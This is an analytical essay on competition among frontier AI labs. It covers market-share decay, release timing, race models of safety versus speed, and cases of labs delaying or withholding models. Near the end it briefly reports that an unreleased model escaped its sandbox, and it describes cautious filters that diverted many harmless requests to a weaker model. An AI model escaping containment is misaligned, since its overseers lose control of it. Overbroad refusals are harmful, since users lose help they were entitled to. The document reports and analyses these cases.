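It's hard to tell who took the share that a model version lost, because a rival releases a comparable model almost every month. A version's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after such a release. It fell by 0.24 in the few four-week periods without one, though most of those periods involved weaker versions.

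Zhang and colleagues therefore used old versions as a baseline. They assumed that a version's appeal to developers stops changing once it is 26 weeks old, as long as its price stays the same. So if the old versions' combined share falls by 5% in a week, the alternatives must have become more attractive by about that much. The economists then credited this increase in appeal to whichever models gained share.

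By this accounting, rivals' newer versions took 84% of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year, and the same lab's newer versions took 14%. Almost none of the loss came from price changes on older versions.

The figure for rivals is uncertain. It is based on 28 versions and has a 95% interval of 63% to 112%. (It can exceed 100% because a version may also gain some appeal of its own.) It drops to 53% if the baseline includes only versions at least a year old, although hardly any existed in the early part of the data. If developers see a lab's new model as a closer substitute for its old one than a rival's model is, the lab's own releases account for about a third of the loss.

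Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's own release accounted for an unusually large part of the loss, though rivals released comparable models in the same weeks.

The finding on price also needs some care, because if a rival's new model is both cheaper and better, all its gains count as gains for a newer version and none as price competition. Labs compete on price mostly by releasing new models. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, launched with token prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

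### Fast in programming, flat in translation

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses. Within each one, Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly a frontier version's share of tokens declined.

| Use | Part of all classified tokens | Weekly decline (log points) | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 0.081 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 0.049 | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 0.047 | 15 weeks |
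| Role-play | 10% | 0.024 | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 3% | 0.037 | 19 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | 0.000 | – |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.019 | 37 weeks |

Programmers were also the quickest to upgrade in Demirer and colleagues' data, probably because a better model makes more difference to their work. In 2026, model versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens.

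The figure for translation is zero because translators adopt new models slowly. A version's share keeps rising for much of its first year, and the average hides the later decline.

### The decay rule

Zhang and colleagues explain these rates with a model of how developers choose. Leaving price aside, version i's share of the market is

sᵢ = e^(θkᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(θkₘ)

where kᵢ is the version's capability, θ is how strongly developers respond to capability, and the sum runs over every model on sale, including version i. One unit of capability is one standard deviation across the models on sale. The estimate of θ is 2.74, which means that a model one unit more capable than another gets about 15 times its share.

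A version's own k never changes after release, so its share can move only because the sum changes. If all the alternatives improve by g units a year, the version's log share falls each year by

θ × (1 − sᵢ) × g

The term (1 − sᵢ) is there because the version's own part of the sum doesn't grow.

Suppose a version has 10% of the market and every alternative improves by 0.1 units, which is about five weeks of progress at the frontier. Each alternative's term in the sum grows by a factor of e^(0.274), or 1.32. The version's share falls by more than a fifth, to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1.32), or 7.8%, even though its own quality hasn't changed.

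The rule gives a decline of 2.78 log points a year for a typical frontier version with 1.6% of the market, at the measured pace of 1.03 units a year. The accounting of who gained share, which doesn't use θ or g, gives a decline of 2.56 log points a year.

The rule is also accurate on average across the twelve uses, with a median ratio of measured to predicted decline of 1.02. It is less accurate for individual uses. Shares fall 1.4 times as fast as predicted in programming and 0.6 times as fast in role-play. For translation, the rule predicts a clear decline that didn't happen.

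One result does not fit the rule well. In the eight weeks after the release of a comparable rival, older versions lost about the same share whether the rival was slightly weaker or clearly better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between releases, since an eight-week period contains three such releases on average. That seems plausible, but it means the support for the rule comes from broad averages rather than the effects of individual releases.

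Taken at face value, the rule implies that a lab with 27% of the market would lose about 87% of its share in a year if it stopped releasing models while its rivals kept pace with the frontier. If all the closed labs stopped together, each would still lose about 41% to open-weight models. The second estimate depends on open models improving as fast as before, which is doubtful if their makers learn partly from the closed ones.

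A lab's know-how lasts much longer than any of its model versions. When a release puts a lab ahead of the other leading labs, its lead takes roughly 12 to 17 months to halve. But the lab can sell its know-how only by putting it into new versions.

### What a six-week delay costs

The weekly rate can be turned into a rough price for waiting. This is an illustration, not something Zhang and colleagues measured.

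Suppose a lab finishes a version but releases it six weeks late, while its rivals improve as usual. At each point after release, the version faces competitors that are six weeks further along. If each week of rivals' progress lowers its share by 0.07 log points, its share is always e^(−0.42), or 66%, of what it would have been. The delay therefore reduces the version's lifetime share by about 34%. The reduction is 38% at the rate for programming and 13% at the rate for role-play.

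The loss of revenue would usually be smaller than the loss of share. Some of the 0.07 is share that goes to the lab's own later models, which would probably be late as well. Counting only the four fifths that rivals take, the loss of share falls to 29%. The market also grows during the six-week delay. If it grows as fast as OpenRouter did, a 34% loss of share reduces lifetime revenue by only about 10%. During the delay, the lab still sells its previous version and can improve the new one.

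How much share a lab loses by delaying a release also depends on whether its competitors delay theirs. If every lab held back for the same six weeks and none used the time to improve its models, each version would face the same competition as it would have without the delay, and the labs would lose almost no share.

### Why labs might take turns in the lead

Labs don't release every small improvement immediately, even though waiting is expensive. Zhang and colleagues assume this is because each release has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation, safety work and setting up computers to serve the model. A lab waits as long as another week of improvement would add more to its future profits than it loses by not selling the better model now. The higher the fixed cost, the longer the gap between releases.

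That cost can be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before GPT-6 Astra was released, said the model was the company's first to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and so needed stronger safeguards than earlier models.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a game between two identical labs to study how rivals affect release timing. Research advances at the same steady pace at both labs. Every month, each lab either pays the fixed cost and releases a version at the current frontier, or waits while its existing version falls another month behind. The simulation searches for a pair of strategies in which each lab does the best it can, given what the other does.

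| Cost of one release, as part of the market's yearly revenue | Releases per lab per year | Months after the rival's release | Changes of leader per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 0.8% | 4 to 6 | 1 to 2 | 8 to 12 |
| 1% to 3% | No stable pattern | – | – |
| 4% to 6% | 1.2 to 1.5 | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |

In the stable cases the two labs never release in the same month. They alternate because a lab gains more by being ahead than it loses by being behind. A lab level with its rivals has an estimated 27% of the market, which rises to 46% if it moves 0.3 units ahead and drops to 14% if it falls 0.3 units behind. A lab that spends half its time ahead and half behind therefore averages 30%, more than if it stayed level.

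Real labs only partly match the simulation. Its cheaper releases are about as frequent as the leading labs' releases. But the lead in revenue on OpenRouter didn't alternate much between labs. Anthropic had the most revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, so two identical labs are a poor model of this market. Anthropic's share swung between a third and two thirds as new versions replaced old ones.

Anthropic's timing looks more like the game. It released eight of the 30 frontier versions in the archived part of the data, at a median of one week after a rival's frontier release. No lab can build a model in a week, but it could hold a finished one until the right moment. Rivals released the other 22 versions about once every five weeks, so a date picked at random would fall within four weeks after the latest one about half the time. Anthropic's median is shorter than that, but with only eight releases,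 chance is still a serious alternative explanation.

### Too little innovation, if nobody else gets hurt

Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs invest too little in better models, even though a race in which they mostly take customers from each other sounds wasteful.

When a lab improves its model, its rivals lose profit. The lab ignores that loss, so it has too much reason to invest. Developers, on the other hand, get a better model without paying everything it is worth to them. The lab can't collect that part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to invest. Under the economists' assumptions about pricing, the rivals' loss divided by the developers' unpaid gain is

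(1 − s₀ − s) ÷ (1 − s)

where s is the lab's share and s₀ is the share of open-weight models and other outside options. With s at 27% and s₀ at 19%, the ratio is 0.74. For every $100 million that developers gain without paying for it, rival labs lose $74 million. The remaining $26 million is a benefit to others that the lab doesn't take into account. It exists because some of the lab's new customers come from open-weight models, whose sellers have little profit to lose.

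The simulated game supports the same conclusion. Competing labs release four to six times a year, while a planner acting for labs and developers together would have each lab release 12 times. Two colluding labs would release only three or four times. The planner's figure is sensitive to how much developers care about price, and at one release cost it drops from 12 to six, but it stays above the competitive figure.

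This planner counts labs' profits, developers' gains and the cost of computing and releases. It counts safety work only as part of the cost of a release, and it leaves out harm to anyone else, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a new model. In the example above, the conclusion would reverse if the expected harm from the same improvement were more than $26 million.

The planner's calculation also leaves out the work of testing and moving to each new version, which would be considerable if every lab released one a month. It omits some benefits too, including those to people who use developers' products. The result is best read as a claim that developers and labs together would gain from faster progress, and it leaves open whether society would.

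### The releases of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the three leading labs released models about as often as in the simulation where releases were cheap. The dates for GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 come from OpenAI's list.

| Date | Lab | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
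| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the three labs' new models were within four points of each other on a leading index after the November releases.

OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, eight days after Fable 5.2, and compared the two directly. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. The comparison shows that OpenAI had looked at its rival's scores, but not that it timed the launch as a response, since it could have added the comparison to a launch planned months earlier.

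Releases this frequent also often fall close together by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a model in the top quarter for capability arrived on OpenRouter about once every 13 days. If such releases come at random times, any given day has a 46% chance of falling within eight days after one. OpenAI also had its own reason for the timing. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which left its top model without an update since early September.

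Headlines are a poor guide to why labs release models. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) presented the June announcement as a response to Anthropic. But according to The Information, Altman told staff that OpenAI was starting with a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

### The "code red" of December 2025

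A lab's internal decisions are better evidence that it is reacting to a rival than its release dates. On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he wanted more people and computing power for ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. He also promised that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own sources.

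OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had come 97 days after GPT-5, according to the dates in 9to5Mac.

Gemini 3 can't have caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company had worked on the model for many months. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that outside companies had been testing it for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo. Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge ends on 31 August, well before Gemini 3 appeared.

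BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* repeats a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and brought it forward under pressure from competitors. Simo said that the code red had helped but wasn't why the model came out that week. She had an obvious reason not to make OpenAI look rushed, while The Verge relied on unnamed sources. Most likely, OpenAI had a nearly finished model and released it a week or two early.

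Such alarms aren't rare. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted staff to drop lesser tasks and focus on one goal (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)). Google declared one in 2022, after ChatGPT came out. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he feared and that he expected to end the code red in January (Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*).

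The episode is weaker evidence about competition for developers. Kahn thought OpenAI hoped GPT-5.2 would win programmers back from Claude, but Altman's memo was about ChatGPT, which earns much of its money from consumers. The projects he told staff to delay included AI agents, which developers were about to start buying in huge quantities.

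## How competition affects safety work before release

Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities and builds safeguards against misuse. Both take time, and a lab that releases late loses market share. Researchers had modelled this trade-off long before labs had many customers. Most of their models predict that competition makes labs less careful, but the models differ on whether it helps for labs to know how far along their rivals are.

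### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

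A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility towards rivals. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters more for winning than cutting corners does.

Take two teams with μ = 1.5 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, two things happen:

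- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes one point more likely. That costs it 0.5 points.

At a safety level of 0.9, the gain from cutting corners is 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6 points, so the team does better by cutting them. At 0.6, the gain is only 0.4 points, so the team would do better to be more careful. The two effects balance at a safety level of 0.75, where the chance of disaster is 25%.

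If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. If it leads by Δ, the weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile for the weaker team once the leader's safety level is down to Δ ÷ e. When e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 52%.

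The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk. However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is high. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

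Frontier labs publish their benchmark scores, and the three leading labs' models were within four points of each other in November 2026. In this model of competition, danger is close to its highest when the race is close and everyone can see that it is.

The model probably overstates what a real lab loses by being careful. It assumes a single race with one winner, but a lab that releases six weeks late might lose about a tenth of a version's revenue and can lead again with its next release. The model also leaves out courts, regulators and customers, which could make carelessness expensive.

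### Liability, regulation and customers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe safety as a collective action problem. They argue that every lab would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest. If every lab cuts its testing, their competitive positions hardly change and all their products are riskier.

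Like AI labs, drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for much of the harm they cause.

Suppose rushing a release would earn a lab an extra $50 million but cause $200 million of expected harm. The lab would still profit from rushing if lawsuits, fines and lost customers made it bear 10% of that harm, or $20 million, but not if it bore 30%, or $60 million.

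Askell and colleagues expect customer pressure, regulation and liability to be weak protections against unsafe AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and regulators may not know much more. A lab can also move to a country with looser rules. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Liability is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Even Anthropic, valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public, couldn't cover a $5 trillion disaster.

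Their argument depends on labs gaining from being early, though they acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better by copying the leader. The rate at which model versions lose share suggests that being early matters a good deal in programming and much less in translation.

According to Askell and colleagues, labs are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when all are careful and lose a lot when none are. They are also more likely to cooperate if they gain little by cheating and lose little by being careful alone. Trust looks particularly scarce. OpenAI said it planned to cut off Cursor because it distrusted Elon Musk's companies.

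### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play a race in which each ran an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more straight away.

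Games lasted at least five rounds and nine or ten on average. The company that was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but a winner that had played Unsafe might lose everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. They had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum risk would be more careful than those facing 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups barely differed (a standardised effect of −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, with effects of 0.32 to 0.34. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but in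 both the regressions and the discussion, higher risk went with fewer Unsafe choices.

Players mostly responded to each other. When an opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. Some of this may not be copying, because two reckless players can be paired together. In an analysis that allows for differences between pairs, a comparable estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

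The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being a step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the trend was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

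Lab executives may not behave like volunteers playing for small sums. Labs could also have less reason for caution than the volunteers, who bore all the risk themselves, because much of the harm from a careless AI release would fall on others.

### What one lab's restraint would achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of three labs racing through a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that gets through the period sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out what all three stand to gain.

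In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. The term κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at 0.5. The two parts are then 0.75% and 7.5%, so a racing lab needs a reduction of about 8.3% to wait a month.

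A rule that sets the same pace for every lab would require a reduction of only 0.25%. When all labs wait together, none falls behind the others, and the rule accounts for the whole risk rather than one lab's third of it.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Same race, with safety's share of computing raised from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
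| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The same progress takes 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. If one lab slows down alone, risk falls by only 27% as much as it does under the common rule.

Labs also speed up when safety research lowers the danger, which offsets part of the gain. If that research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. With the speedup, it would fall only to 66%.

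These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. These choices partly determine how important the prize appears. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 44% if the starting risk is 25%. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race, so it can't show how developers' demand for new models affects the pace.

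Gan finds, surprisingly, that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Real open releases come later and leave a lot out.

### When rivals might hold back without a rule

Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would voluntarily slow down. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, and each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Once either firm goes beyond that, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any time.

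A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the risk beyond the safe level is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace together.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can both last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but a permanent race can't.

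With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, two firms that are level each get a payoff of 0.40 if they both pace themselves, compared with 0.345 if they both race. In a similar example by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, a little less than if it had kept racing too. Each firm should therefore slow down only if it expects the other to do the same.

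Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead with an internal model before its rival finds out. In the example with a constant risk of 0.9, pacing lasts only if the rival's response reaches the market before the lead has raised the cheating firm's profit by about 84%.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it can make restraint possible. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to reduce safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other and can respond to cheating by racing. This is more realistic on this point, since labs release models several times a year. But the model assumes that a lab can recognise when a rival has gone beyond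 the safe level, and labs often can't agree on what that level is.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work for GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, and that some testers had less than a week to test o3. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

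OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark, but less convincing for dangers nobody has thought to test for yet.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how thin testing leads to missed dangers, and they name competition between labs as one cause. In a simple version of their model, the chance of noticing that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold is

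1 − e^(−kd)

where d is how far the system is past the threshold and k is how sensitive the tests are. If k × d is 2, the tests catch the problem 86% of the time. If shorter testing halved k, they would catch it 63% of the time. Nobody knows how k actually changes with testing time, and better tests could make up for fewer days.

Labs usually describe their safety tests in a report called a system card or model card. In 2025 several came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

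A lab that published its report late may still have tested the model before release and written up the results afterwards. But developers had to decide whether to adopt these models without seeing the results. Competition is one possible cause of the delays, but reports are also tedious to write, and labs didn't have to publish them on time. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

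### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

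Anthropic's policy already had a similar provision. It allowed weaker safeguards if a rival's carelessness meant that Anthropic's own model added little risk. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation.

Such clauses could discourage a lab from cutting safeguards, because it has less to gain if its rivals will match the cut. The threat of a race restrains the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model in much the same way. But the clauses also allow one careless lab to lower everyone's standards, and the players in the race experiment quickly followed an unsafe opponent. OpenAI's conditions limit this risk, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

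Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a commitment from its original 2023 policy. It had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other labs did. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors rushed ahead. Under the new policy, the company would publish regular reports on risk and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do. It still said it would delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

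Kaplan's argument has some support in theory. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing can lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety. But Gan's model supports a weaker claim, since one lab's restraint still lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. The result could be worse if the other labs are less careful than the one that stops, but Gan's model leaves this case out because its labs are identical. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to drop the promise, because it could lose most of its market during a long pause.

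### Did refusals drive users from Claude Fable to Codex?

Pressure to release early can also change which safeguards a lab builds. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, filters passed requests on some risky subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had set these filters cautiously in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". It expected them to catch some harmless requests but to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

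Anthropic released Fable with a very broad biology filter while its researchers worked on a more precise one, rather than hold the model back until they had made much more progress. A broad filter saves the lab time, but users who ask harmless questions get worse answers. In the last month before launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity.

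*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows that safeguards lowered Fable's score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus completed 17.6% of those passed to it. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks, far more than the 5% of sessions that Anthropic reported for ordinary use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, scored 24.0% on the same test.

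A programmer annoyed by Fable's filters could have switched to Codex the same day, but it's hard to tell how many did so for that reason. Fable was available for only about three days before the US government's order took it offline, and losing the model was a much stronger reason to leave than an occasional refusal. OpenAI was also offering companies two free months of Codex, with a 30-day sign-up period that ended on 12 June, the day of the order. Counting the engineers who switched at one company wouldn't separate these causes, and one manager may decide for a whole team.

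Hua's records of early Fable users cover more than one firm and show little sign that customers punished Anthropic. The share of these users' work with a Claude label more than doubled in the first three days, when the original filters were already running. After Fable returned with a stricter filter, that share was still slightly higher than before the launch, although Fable itself had regained only part of its earlier use.

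Some developers may therefore have avoided the stricter model by choosing another from the same lab. The labels cover too little of developers' work to rule out a small move to Codex. A better test would give a random half of users a more precise filter and compare how many in each half cancelled or spent less.

### What business buyers pay for

Business customers do pay for some kinds of safety. Verint, for instance, rejected some possible replacements for Claude 3 Haiku partly because of bias and privacy concerns, before testing how well they answered questions. Reliability is also worth paying for, because fixing a failed task can cost far more than using a better model.

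Security concerns probably also help closed models sell to enterprises at much higher prices than open ones. But closed models often perform better, so the price gap doesn't measure how much enterprises will pay for safety.

Business customers mostly want protection for themselves. A bank benefits directly if a model keeps its data private and makes fewer mistakes. It gains very little if the model refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen, and it loses something if the filter that blocks such requests also blocks its own harmless ones. Competition for business customers should push labs to make models more reliable and secure, but it gives them much less reason to spend extra weeks protecting people who aren't customers.

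## Why labs sometimes delay or withhold models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back. This is surprising if customers don't pay a lab to protect people who aren't its customers, and if the lab loses market share with every week of delay. How much can be learned about competition from these decisions depends on how much the labs lost by waiting, since a lab that accepts a small loss may not accept a large one.

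### Mythos and Project Glasswing

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that it was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish. Anthropic gave selected partners early access through Project Glasswing so they could look for vulnerabilities before the public could use the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

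About two months later, Anthropic put the filtered Claude Fable 5 on general sale and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners.

Waiting to release Mythos seems to have done Anthropic little harm. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, mostly from models it was already selling. It was also short of computing power, and would have had to take many of the chips needed to serve Mythos from customers using Opus. And if Mythos was the first model to carry out a full intrusion, Anthropic was probably far enough ahead to delay the release.

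Anthropic limited access and gave it to people who repair software. Concern about safety explains this better than a chip shortage, which could explain the limit but not the choice of who got access. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be careful, because a wave of attacks carried out with Claude would have badly hurt its business.

Competition may still have limited how long Anthropic waited, since it launched Fable before its more precise biology filter was ready.

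### OpenAI's pause in training

On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing releases too. OpenAI later described a pause in September, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The reports may describe two pauses or one long one.

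OpenAI's training pause hardly slowed its releases. It launched four models in September, presumably because they were nearly finished when the pause began. A pause in training mainly delays models that a lab would have sold months later, so OpenAI's revenue growth of nearly 50% that quarter is unsurprising. OpenAI says it paused "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

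OpenAI may have given up less by pausing training because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that aren't needed for training can be used to serve paying customers. But OpenAI says it also paused testing of its most capable models, which normally takes far less computing power than training, so the shortage probably wasn't the main reason for the pause.

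OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and its top model then went almost 11 weeks without an update. Even so, the share of Ramp's business customers that paid OpenAI didn't fall in October. OpenAI had cheaper new models to sell in the meantime, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra.

### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab that stops selling a model can still use it to help build the next one, so withholding a model slows release but not necessarily development.

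Suppose a finished model would earn a lab $200 million a month after running costs. If the chips needed to serve customers could instead run experiments worth $150 million a month, keeping the model private costs the lab only $50 million a month. The delay may even lengthen the lab's lead, because rivals can't distil a model they can't access.

Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on the same day the company reported how much work its own agents were doing. If OpenAI had slowed only its releases, those agents could have kept working.

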